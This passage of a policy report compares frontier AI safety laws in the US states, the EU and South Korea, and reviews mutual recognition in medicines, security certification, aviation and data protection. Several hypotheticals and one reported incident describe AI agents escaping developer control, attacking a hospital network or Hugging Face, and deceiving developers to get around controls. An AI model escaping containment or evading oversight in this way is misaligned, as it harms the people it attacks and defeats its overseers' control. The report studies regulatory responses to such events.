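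Eight days later, the task force's head, Jay Clayton, was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days from its creation, until the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. Even a binding duty to report incidents to Washington would not require anyone to judge whether a protocol was good enough to prevent them.

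### The United Kingdom and South Korea

American developers want access to the UK market, but the UK has no frontier AI statute that sets conditions on that access, so UK AISI can only advise. British criminal law would not fill this gap. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 can apply to a person abroad who breaks into a computer in Britain, but prosecutors must prove that they intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. A developer whose agent had escaped by accident would probably have a good defence.

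South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Large foreign companies without an office in the country must appoint a domestic representative. Developers of the most powerful systems must identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A foreign company's domestic representative makes this submission.

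The ministry can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to correct or stop them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A fine that small would barely affect a frontier developer, so the ministry has to rely more on its power to issue orders and on the company's wish to keep its Korean customers. The country's AI safety institute does research and testing but does not have these powers.

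### Four ways to allocate approval

If governments decided to require approval, they would have to settle who gives it. They could leave the decision to the developer's home authority, or let each host authority decide for its own market. Several countries could also appoint one lead authority to handle a developer for all of them, or their institutes could form a joint panel to review the protocol and reach one decision.

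The EU's member states have gone further than appointing a lead authority. They have given the Commission sole responsibility for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, so a developer deals with the Commission's AI Office instead of 27 national regulators. Countries outside the EU have nothing comparable, though *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the AI Office and UK AISI agree on who evaluates which systems. The joint tests by the British and American institutes in 2024 are a modest precedent for a panel, but the two institutes did not have to reach a common verdict.

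Suppose the San Francisco company moves its headquarters to a country with no AI law. Under home approval, it would escape its old authority, and its new one might lack both the experts and the will to review its protocol. Governments might even compete for developers by offering easy approvals. A frontier company could not move its staff and computing power quickly, and the US might restrict what it took. But it could move its legal seat more easily, so a home rule should define a company's home as the place where it does its main work.

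If a developer moved its seat to another country, host approval would still apply, because the company would still need permission to sell in each market. A lead authority would keep its role if the countries chose it for its expertise or number of users rather than because the developer had its seat there. A panel would keep its authority as long as that authority came from the countries where the company sells its models.

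Kenya belongs to the Network but may lack the market leverage to insist on its own review. If it demanded one, an American developer might leave the Kenyan market. Kenyans would lose the product and remain exposed to attacks by people using it elsewhere. Under home approval, Kenya would depend on an American authority to consider its interests. A lead authority could serve Kenya better if it had to consult Kenya and answer its objections, but it could still overrule them.

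A joint panel would give Kenya a vote and access to expertise it might not have at home. The vote would have little effect unless larger markets agreed to act on the panel's decisions. Malta and Estonia have that backing within the EU, where a developer that defies the AI Office risks losing access to all 27 member countries. Larger countries would have to accept that a panel might sometimes refuse a model they wanted, which makes this arrangement much harder to agree on than joint testing.

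Suppose the company learns on a Friday that its agents can escape from the test environment its protocol tells staff to keep using, so the protocol needs an urgent change. A single authority, whether home or lead, could approve the change over the weekend if it kept experts on call. A panel would need members in several time zones to read the evidence and vote. Separate approvals would be worst, because one host might accept the new rule while another was still considering it.

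That delay would affect training as well as sales. A company can release a model in Britain and hold it back in France, but it trains the model only once, so it cannot apply different containment rules for British and French users during that training run. If every host had to approve the rules for training, the slowest authority could delay a safety improvement for everybody.

Authorities could reduce the problem by letting a company tighten its protocol immediately and reviewing the change afterwards. A change that weakened the protocol would have to wait for approval. The EU's Code of Practice already lets companies adopt changes before they send them to the AI Office, whether the new rules are weaker or stricter. Some changes would be hard to classify. A company might replace human monitoring with an automatic system and call the new protocol stricter, while a regulator might think the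 system less reliable.

Each arrangement therefore suits a different part of a protocol. Rules for training and internal testing need one decision that applies everywhere, preferably from an authority that can enter the company's premises. The home authority can best enforce that decision, and a panel could let other countries help make it. Host authorities can set their own release conditions, such as which safeguards a public version must have, because the company can vary these between markets.

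The San Francisco company's home authorities do not currently approve protocols. The EU could require approval before release by changing its law, and the UK could do so by passing one. Neither could directly supervise training in Texas, but each could refuse to admit a model unless the developer proved it had trained the model safely.

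## What happens when national standards differ?

A large American developer already has to satisfy several governments. The EU, three US states and South Korea have passed safety rules for advanced models, but the rules differ on which models they cover, what a protocol must contain and how quickly a company must report an accident. A company can deal with most of these differences by following the strictest rule, but a few could make it impossible to obey every government. Some dangerous events may also fall outside every law.

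### The rules side by side

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the model for New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which repeat its main definitions almost word for word. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but companies have until 2028 to publish a protocol and hire an auditor, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

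In the EU, the AI Act sets the duties, and the optional Code of Practice describes one way to meet them.

| | EU (Act and Code) | California | New York | Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ or more, set by decree |
| Revenue | No minimum | Above $500 million for protocol duties | Same as California | Same as California | No minimum for safety duties |
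| Risks | Weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and others the developer identifies | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Same as California | Same as California | Risks throughout the system's life |
| Parts of a protocol | Risk tiers, limits of acceptable risk, safeguards, forecasts | Thresholds, safeguards, security, internal use | Same topics, "in detail" | Same as California | No set list in the act |
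| Outside assessment | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | None required, but the developer must disclose any | Same as California | Annual audit | None required |
| Publication | Full text to the AI Office, with a public summary if needed | On the company's website, with redactions | Same as California | Same, plus the redacted audit report | Results go to the ministry |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Same as New York | No fixed number of days in the act |

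An operation is a single arithmetic calculation. The number used in training is a rough guide to a model's abilities, and a company can estimate it before training begins. In the three states, 10²⁶ operations is a fixed threshold. The EU figure creates a presumption, and *Article 51* also lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

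The American laws cover only catastrophes. A single incident must threaten the harm shown in the table, and the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A model that helped thousands of people commit small frauds would not meet this test, however large the total losses.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also requires more precise commitments than the state laws do. A company must justify its criteria for acceptable risk, state which safeguards it would need at each level of risk, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its existing models have reached. The state laws don't require such a forecast. They require a company to describe its thresholds and safeguards, and in California and Illinois it need only describe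 how it "approaches" each topic.

Illinois comes closest to an outside review of a protocol. Its auditors will see unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's protocol requirements and describes any serious departures. The act does not require the auditor to decide whether the developer set its danger thresholds at the right level, so a foreign institute would still have to judge that itself.

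### A model between the two thresholds

Suppose a US company with annual revenue above $500 million trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and sells it in Europe and across the United States. That amount of computation is five times the EU threshold and half the American one.

In the EU, the law presumes that the model carries systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's severe risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The company may contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not justify it, according to *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

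In California, New York and Illinois, the model does not count as a frontier model. The company's revenue makes no difference, because the $500 million test only adds duties for companies that have crossed the compute threshold. If the company has trained another model above 10²⁶, it must publish a protocol, but only for that larger model. South Korea's safety duties do not apply to the smaller model either.

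The state laws count the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's total, so if the company used more than another 5 × 10²⁵ operations to improve the model, all three states would then treat it as a frontier model.

In all three states, a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a short transparency report and report incidents, but its revenue would be too low for it to need a protocol. It would need one in the EU, perhaps in a simplified form.

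The thresholds may move closer together. The European Commission can amend its figure, and under *Recital 111* it is expected to do so as training becomes more efficient. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to update the state's definitions, taking into account similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. But neither government has to adopt the other's number.

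### One incident, several deadlines

Now suppose the company has signed the Code and released a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. In March 2027, an agent built on this model escapes the company's control and breaks into a hospital's network in Lyon. It permanently destroys systems essential to the hospital's operation, and a patient dies. On day zero, the company learns that its model was responsible.

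| Deadline | Who must receive a report |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | A suitable police or public safety agency, under all three state laws, if the incident still threatens lives |
| Day 2 | The EU's AI Office, because the agent has irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure |
| Day 3 | New York's AI office, and Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Day 5 | The AI Office, if the company had to report only a serious cybersecurity breach |
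| Day 10 | The AI Office, if it had to report only a death |
| Day 15 | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Every four weeks | The AI Office, with updates until the company resolves the incident |
| 60 days after that | The AI Office, with a final report |

BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the two-day and five-day limits, and Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) describes the later updates. The Lyon attack fits several of the EU's categories, so the company has to meet the shortest deadline, two days.

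The company would sensibly write one report by day two and send it to everyone. The EU version takes the most work because it must eventually cover the chain of events, the company's corrections and the root cause. The US states mainly want the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. According to MLex, the Commission published a template for the EU report in November 2025, and a company could easily take the answers for the states from a completed copy.

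The deadlines differ in when they start. California gives a company 15 days from when it discovers a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so the company cannot wait for a full investigation.

If the agent had attacked a hospital in Leeds instead, none of these laws would have required the company to tell the British government. Illinois and California do not include foreign governments among the bodies with which officials may share a report. New York's AI office may send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and the act does not limit these to American ones. On its face, that would let New York warn UK AISI, although the legislature may not have had foreign institutes in mind.

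### Overlaps, conflicts and gaps

A company can comply with some differing rules by following the strictest one, as with the incident deadlines. A report filed on day two also meets the 15-day deadline. Similarly, a company that commissions an audit for Illinois breaks no rule in California. The main burden is extra staff time, although a report written after two days will contain more mistakes than one written after 15. The state laws allow for this by letting companies amend their reports.

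A developer could face national rules that it cannot obey at the same time. Suppose the US Commerce Department restored its June 2026 ban on giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 without a licence, and the EU AI Office then demanded access to evaluate the model. Anthropic would have to disobey one of them unless Commerce granted a licence. It might avoid further demands by withdrawing the model from Europe, but European customers would lose it. No such clash occurred in June, because the ban ended a month before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

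Secrecy could cause a similar problem. The state laws let a company remove details from its published protocol to protect US national security, whereas the Code requires it to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Normally the company can do both. But if it had set a threshold using classified American test results and included them in the protocol, it could not lawfully send the AI Office the full document. It could keep the results in a separate file, but then the AI Office would not have a full explanation of the threshold.

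The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is probably a real example of a gap. Public accounts describe no deaths, injuries or damage close to $1 billion. Without such harm, California's SB 53 would treat the attack as a critical safety incident only if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, the law would not have required OpenAI to report the attack to the state.

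EU law might not fully cover the attack either, because it excludes testing before release. California and EU law could therefore each leave part of the same event uncovered, for unrelated reasons. A company cannot fix this by following the strictest rule, because there may be no rule that applies. Such gaps matter more for public safety than duplicate reports do, even though companies have more reason to complain about the duplicates.

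### Do strict rules spread?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the tendency of EU rules to shape products sold elsewhere. A company that wants European customers has to meet European rules. If making a separate version for other countries would cost more than it saved, the company follows those rules everywhere. Other governments may then copy the law, partly because their own companies already comply.

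The benefits of training rules seem to spread easily across borders, because precautions that a company takes to satisfy EU regulators also protect people in Brazil. Safeguards on the released product spread less easily, since a company could, for example, block certain requests only in Europe.

There is some evidence that AI rules spread. Most large American developers signed the EU's Code, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the Code might shape expectations worldwide. The clearest copying has happened within the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as an emerging common model for regulating frontier developers.

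Several leading developers had published protocols before either the EU or California required them, as the California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53. The laws may have made those protocols more complete and harder to abandon. It is therefore hard to tell how much European law has shaped a company's worldwide practice.

Copying has also weakened some rules. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law, and she signed the final amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties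 to $1 million and $3 million.

An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a State Assembly analysis. California dropped the requirement, and Illinois then adopted one that starts in 2028. A common template can therefore lower standards in one state while helping another set stricter ones.

A company may write a separate document to comply with one jurisdiction's law. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's law, in addition to its existing company-wide Responsible Scaling Policy. Having two documents lets the company promise more in its voluntary policy than it would want a prosecutor to enforce. The document with legal force in California may therefore not be the one that best shows a foreign reviewer how the company makes decisions.

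### Do developers look for lenient rules?

The opposite worry is that developers will choose the places with the weakest rules and that governments will relax their own rules to keep developers from leaving. Economists call this a race to the bottom.

Developers have sometimes avoided strict rules. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code. In 2024 it excluded people and companies based in the EU from its licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, having earlier said it was withholding such models because European regulation was unpredictable. That dispute was mostly about personal data, not catastrophic risk, but it showed that a company may keep a product out of Europe instead of applying European rules everywhere.

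Some legislators have proposed lenient terms. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for mass deaths or $1 billion in damage if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill as introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, did not require an audit. The state enacted the stricter SB 315 as its frontier safety law.

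Companies have shown little sign so far of moving to escape safety rules. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, more than a year after California passed SB 53. Moving would gain them little, because whether these laws apply depends mostly on how much computing power a company has used and where people use its models. New York's act applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so a company would have to give up its customers there, as well as any office, to escape it.

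Lobbying costs a developer less than moving, because a developer that persuades a large state to weaken a bill gets more lenient rules without losing customers. Governments worried about a race to the bottom should probably focus more on how these laws change before they take effect than on where companies put their headquarters.

### Technical standards

Governments could also refer to the same technical standard in different laws. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint subcommittee on AI, in which national delegations have equal votes. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), the subcommittee had by then published documents on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks.

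This process is slow because members have to propose a standard and the subcommittee then has to reach consensus on it. ISO and IEC usually revise standards every five years, although a committee can start sooner. Both organizations charge for access to most of their standards. Much of their early AI work dealt with AI in general, so it gives little guidance on, say, when a model's hacking ability should stop a company from releasing it.

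European standards have more legal force. CEN and CENELEC write standards that the EU can recognise under the AI Act, and a company that follows a recognised standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers. CEN and CENELEC have focused on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than on frontier models. The Act lets developers of the most capable models rely on the Code until a suitable standard exists.

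NIST's guidance is voluntary, but American companies know it well and NIST's experts contribute to international standards. In 2024 NIST listed shared testing methods and incident response plans among the subjects ready for standardisation, but judged that methods for explaining a model's internal workings needed more research first. Incident reporting is a promising place to start because governments can agree on what a report should contain without agreeing on how much risk to accept.

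The national AI institutes could help, since they employ technical experts and already work together. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three possible groups:

- **The signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration.** They could move fastest and might agree on safety thresholds, but countries outside the group would have less reason to accept the results.
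- **The US and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories.** They could agree on basic safety practices, such as plans for responding to incidents.
- **A worldwide group like the ISO and IEC subcommittee.** It would have the most legitimacy, but it would be slow and have less expertise in frontier models.

The paper is probably too hopeful about thresholds, because the Seoul signatories would also have to agree on how much danger to tolerate.

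The institutes' work already has a small place in European law. A company that has signed the Code must consider relevant information from outside initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose when it lists the risks its model might pose. The Code names the Network, by its old name, as an example. If the Network's members identified a new danger and the AI Office endorsed their work, signatories would have to consider it.

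The state laws are weaker on this point. They require a company to explain how it incorporates national and international standards into its protocol but do not specify which standards it must use.

Political rivalry may slow all of this. CEPA warns that if every government develops its own standards, companies could face a confusing mix of evaluations. It notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a US-led forum to set standards, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports a US standards body. Such a body could draw on the companies' expertise, but other countries would have to trust rules that the developers' home government had shaped.

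### When one law accepts another

A government can also include a clause in its law to treat compliance with another law as sufficient. All three state laws include such a clause, but it covers only compliance with federal rules.

California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal standard instead. If the developer fails to meet that standard, it breaks California law. If the federal standard becomes too weak, California must withdraw the designation.

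The clause includes guidance documents, so a voluntary federal standard could qualify. For example, if the White House's Super Intelligence Force published a strict enough standard for the incident reports it has demanded, California could designate that standard and penalise any developer that chose to follow it but then did not.

New York's clause also covers only incident reports, but it usefully requires a developer that follows the federal standard to send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to federal authorities. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard includes independent audits and equivalent rules on incidents and catastrophic risk.

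None of these clauses accepts foreign rules, but SB 3444, the Illinois bill with the liability shield, would have. A developer with a similar safety protocol could have met the bill's conditions by agreeing to follow the EU requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The bill did not require the AI Office to confirm that the developer was following them. The developer could also have met the conditions by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency or complying with another state's similar law.

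A host country could borrow from New York and Illinois by accepting an incident report in the American format, provided that the company sent a copy directly to the host's own institute. Britain, for instance, could then learn of an attack within 72 hours without writing a new form or waiting for an American official to share the report. Britain would need its own legislation to make this reporting compulsory.

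### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can override state law, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. But Congress has been reluctant to use this power on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to pressure the states directly. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with laws that the administration considered onerous also risked losing some federal broadband funding. The order called for a legislative proposal that would let Congress replace conflicting state rules, but it could not itself repeal a state law.

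It did not stop the states either. New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its own law the following year. In July 2026, Morrison Foerster was still advising developers to prepare to comply with it. Congress had not overridden the three frontier safety laws by then, so companies had to plan for all of them.

What Congress does next matters to foreign governments. If it replaced the state laws with weaker federal rules, other countries could lose access to the protocols that companies must now publish and to the audit reports due in Illinois from 2028. If it created a federal body with the power to review protocols, other countries could deal with one national authority instead of several states. That body's decisions would also be the first American decisions on protocols that other countries could consider accepting.

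## How has mutual recognition worked in other regulated fields?

Regulators in several other fields accept some decisions by foreign authorities. Drug inspectors rely on one another's factory visits, and aviation authorities build on one another's approval of new aircraft. In each field, the authorities accept one specified piece of work and decide the rest themselves. At times, trust has broken down or fallen short of what the negotiators hoped for.

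### Medicines

A company that sells a medicine in both Europe and the United States must show regulators in both places that its factories follow good manufacturing practice, a set of rules on things such as raw materials, hygiene and record-keeping. German inspectors might therefore visit a factory in Germany, followed by inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checking much the same things.

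The EU and the US tried to reduce this kind of duplication in 1998 with a mutual recognition agreement covering telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic interference, electrical safety, recreational boats, medicines and medical devices. The part on medicines was "never fully implemented", according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026).

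The telecommunications part worked better because it required less of regulators. A European laboratory could test a telephone against American rules, so the US gave up little except the choice of laboratory. For medical devices and electrical safety, American regulators insisted on judging European assessors themselves. The US workplace safety agency wanted each European laboratory to apply for approval much as an American one would, so mutual recognition would have added little. For medicines, the FDA had to be satisfied that dozens of European officials inspected factories as well as its own staff did, which trade negotiators had promised before the FDA had checked.

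The EU and the US replaced the medicines part of their mutual recognition agreement in 2017. The EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017) defines accepting an inspection document as agreeing "to rely on the factual findings in such document". The FDA can therefore accept a French inspector's account of a factory near Lyon and still decide whether the factory broke American law. Each side also still decides which medicines to allow on its market.

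The new text also set a more realistic test for trusting a foreign inspectorate. In 2012 Congress had allowed the FDA to recognise foreign inspectorates that it found "capable", even if they did not use the FDA's procedures. Both sides agreed on seven criteria: the legal power to inspect, a proper way of handling conflicts of interest, the ability to assess risks, good oversight of factories, enough resources, trained inspectors, and the means to act against bad drugs.

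The EU had to assess only the FDA. It audited the agency, compared the two sets of rules and confirmed in June 2017 that the FDA met its standard. The FDA had to assess 28 countries, because each EU member runs its own inspections. It began by observing European inspectorates' audits of one another. BioPharm International's *EU and US Pledge to Recognize Each Other’s GMP Inspections* reports that the FDA had observed 14 of these audits by March 2017, including one of Sweden by Norway and the UK.

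Each country then sent the FDA the audit report, four of its inspection reports, the training records of the inspectors involved, a questionnaire on conflicts of interest and a list of its factories. Two FDA teams reviewed the documents and had 70 days for each country once they received a translation.

Deadlines kept the process moving. Recognition could not start until the FDA had assessed eight countries. On 31 October, the FDA (2017) announced its first results, which found exactly eight capable: Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the UK. The arrangement took effect the next day. It would have ended on 15 July 2019 if every country had sent its papers on time and the FDA had still not assessed them all. The FDA approved Germany on 26 June and Slovakia, the last country, on 11 July.

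Once every country had passed, European importers could also stop retesting each batch of American-made medicine on arrival. No country could have this benefit sooner, so the stronger inspectorates had a reason to help the weaker ones.

Either side can still refuse a particular document, for example if the inspection report is inconsistent or the product turns out to have defects, but it must give its reasons. In exceptional cases, it can also inspect a factory itself after notifying the other side. If it loses confidence in a whole inspectorate, it can suspend recognition of that inspectorate alone, and it normally continues to accept documents issued before the suspension. European inspectorates must undergo an audit every five or six years to keep their status, and the FDA may observe these audits.

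EMA mentions no suspensions in its June 2026 account. The two sides have extended the arrangement slowly. They added veterinary medicines in 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the European veterinary inspectorates in May 2026. They were supposed to consider adding vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma by July 2022, but had still not added them four years later. Since October 2025, European authorities have also been able to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections in other countries, such as India.

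The UK was among the first eight countries, but it lost its place under the EU agreement after leaving the EU. It now has its own agreement with the US, according to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*.

### Security products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The manufacturer describes the protection it claims its product offers. A licensed laboratory tests those claims, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, the other member countries recognise that certificate, so the manufacturer does not have to pay for the same evaluation again.

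Some members issue certificates and accept those of others, while the rest only accept them. An accepting country can use evaluations that it may lack the laboratories to do itself, but its own manufacturers have to go abroad for a certificate. A country that wants to start issuing certificates must first let experts from other members watch its certification body at work on real products. Other members reassess the body from time to time afterwards.

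Under the arrangement, members must recognise evaluations only up to a certain level of thoroughness. The Common Criteria have seven assurance levels, which describe how closely the laboratory examined a product, not how secure the product is. At level 1, the laboratory runs basic tests of whether the product does what its manufacturer claims. At level 4, it also studies the detailed design and source code, and at level 7 it checks mathematical proofs about the design.

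Under the version of the arrangement agreed in 2000, members recognised certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the limit to level 2, except for products evaluated against a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements that experts from several countries write together for one type of product, such as a firewall. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from the German certification body BSI, explains that members recognise a more thorough evaluation only up to the limit. If Germany certifies a smart card at level 5 without such a profile, Japan only has to recognise the result as level 2.

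The members narrowed recognition because certificates at the same level could mean different things. A manufacturer could largely choose its own security claims, so two firewalls certified at level 4 might have passed tests for quite different protections. A more thorough evaluation also depends more on the evaluator's skill and judgement, which a foreign buyer cannot assess from the certificate. A shared profile addresses both problems by specifying what the laboratory must test and, in part, how.

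Members can also decline to recognise a certificate if recognising it would conflict with their laws, particularly if the product will protect classified information. A defence ministry buying encryption for secret messages can therefore insist on its own evaluation. The arrangement is not legally binding, so the other members cannot take a member to court for refusing a certificate. Its value depends on governments continuing to find one another's certificates useful.

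European countries have gone further among themselves. Several of them long recognised one another's certificates at higher levels for products such as smart cards. The EU now has a certification scheme based on the same criteria but with the force of EU law. CSEC, the Swedish certification body, has had to publish procedures for running the European scheme alongside the worldwide arrangement. The smaller group can agree to recognise more because its members share laws and have worked together for longer.

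### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of a new Boeing aircraft, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies that of a new Airbus. Before airlines across the Atlantic can use the aircraft, their own authority has to validate the certification. That authority reviews selected parts of the design and relies on the home authority for the rest.

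The *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Community*, an aviation treaty in force since May 2011, requires each side to accept the other's findings and approvals on terms set out in annexes. The two sides write an annex only where they agree that their rules and practices are "sufficiently compatible". They do not accept each other's standards as such, so the FAA may check an Airbus against American requirements where these differ from European ones.

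The treaty also covers findings by people outside government. The FAA lets qualified staff at manufacturers make some safety findings on its behalf, and Europe agreed to treat these as if the FAA had made them. When EASA relies on the FAA, it may therefore be relying on Boeing's assessment of its own aircraft.

#### What Europe missed

Boeing applied to the American and European aviation authorities, the FAA and EASA, for approval of the 737 MAX in June 2012, and both approved it in March 2017. EASA had concentrated on the features it knew to be new or difficult, such as the larger engines, the cockpit displays and the electronic controls for panels on the wings.

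The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did not closely examine the Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS to the agency as either a new or a critical function. EASA had the power to examine MCAS, but it chose what to examine partly based on what others told it.

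A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days later, telling airlines to revise their procedures, and Europe's regulator, EASA, adopted it the same day. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. EASA grounded the aircraft on 12 March, a day before the FAA did.

EASA could do this without suspending the treaty because Article 15 lets each side take immediate safety measures, as long as it informs the other within 15 days. Suspension would have taken much longer, since it is allowed only after consultations have failed to settle the disagreement and then requires 30 days' notice.

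HeraldNet reported that Patrick Ky, EASA's director, told the European Parliament that the FAA had been wrong to delegate the safety assessment of MCAS to Boeing. "This would not happen in our system," he said. But Europe had accepted the American system of delegation in the treaty. Because EASA had promised to treat delegated findings as the FAA's own, it depended on how well the FAA supervised the people making them.

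#### A closer European review

EASA then spent more than 20 months on its own review. It examined the whole flight control system instead of only MCAS, which irked Boeing and some American officials, according to Claims Journal (2021). In this wider review, for example, EASA identified a risk that damage to one bundle of wires could also force the nose down, and Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could fly again.

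When EASA cleared the MAX in January 2021, Ky said the agency had tested the aircraft itself, in the air and in simulators, and "did not rely on others to do this for us", as AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports. This was almost true, but according to a footnote in EASA's own report, the agency relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator. It was sensible to use some foreign work even in a review designed to be independent.

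The accidents also changed how EASA treats other American aircraft. In the years before them, the FAA and EASA had been moving towards checking less of each other's work. A September 2017 revision of their procedures allowed each to accept more of the other's approvals without any technical involvement, according to AviTrader's *FAA and EASA update aviation safety agreement* (2017). That revision came too late to have affected the original review of the MAX.

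In January 2021 Ky told the Parliament that EASA had "stopped this trend" and would review more American projects independently. The FAA's failure on the MAX had also made Europe more cautious about relying on its other partners. According to AIN's *EASA To Strengthen Safety Reviews of U.S.-certified Aircraft* (2021), the change also applied to Canada and Brazil, although neither country's authority had been responsible for certifying the plane.

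Travel Weekly's *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same* reports Ky's warning that this closer scrutiny would delay new aircraft. Two members of Congress complained to the US Transportation Secretary about the new policy, and the FAA's head, Steve Dickson, replied that his agency took Ky's remarks seriously (AIN's *Dickson* (2021)). Extra checks by one side burden the other side's manufacturers, so a safety decision can easily become a trade dispute.

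The authorities now sort projects by risk. Under the procedures in force since November 2023, most new aircraft designs count as "non-basic", so the validating authority takes part in the technical review, according to EASA's *EU/US BASA Safety Emphasis Items (SEI) List for CS-23*. Some simple products, such as piston engines and propellers, usually get a lighter check. EASA also publishes a list of subjects for large aircraft that it wants to examine itself. An American change that affects one of these subjects cannot be accepted routinely.

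Relations had recovered by June 2026. Shepardson's *US, Europe near approval of Boeing 737 MAX 7, 10 airplanes* reports that both authorities were close to approving two more versions of the MAX and were preparing an agreement to share more data. The treaty had survived the worst failure in its history. Its terms allowed EASA to check more, so EASA did not have to choose between trusting the FAA completely and leaving.

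### Personal data

The EU restricts transfers of personal data to other countries because a company could otherwise escape European privacy law by moving its records abroad. Under Article 45 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Commission can find that a country protects data adequately. Companies may then send data there much as they would send it from France to Spain.

This is equivalence rather than mutual recognition. Even when the EU and Japan recognised each other's protections on the same day in 2019, they did so in two legally separate decisions.

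The Commission examines the country's privacy laws, the independence of its regulators, the remedies open to individuals and the government's access to data. It must review each finding at least every four years. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though its rules need not be identical.

The United States has failed this test twice. It has no general federal privacy law, so the Commission approved special arrangements in which American companies promised to follow a set of privacy principles. The Commission adopted the first, Safe Harbour, in 2000. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance in 2013, Max Schrems, an Austrian campaigner, complained about Facebook's transfers of his data from Ireland to the US.

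The Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour in October 2015. It objected that American authorities could get general access to the content of people's communications and that Europeans had no legal remedy. It also ruled that national privacy regulators must investigate complaints like Schrems's even when the Commission has found a country's data protection adequate, though only the Court can overturn the finding.

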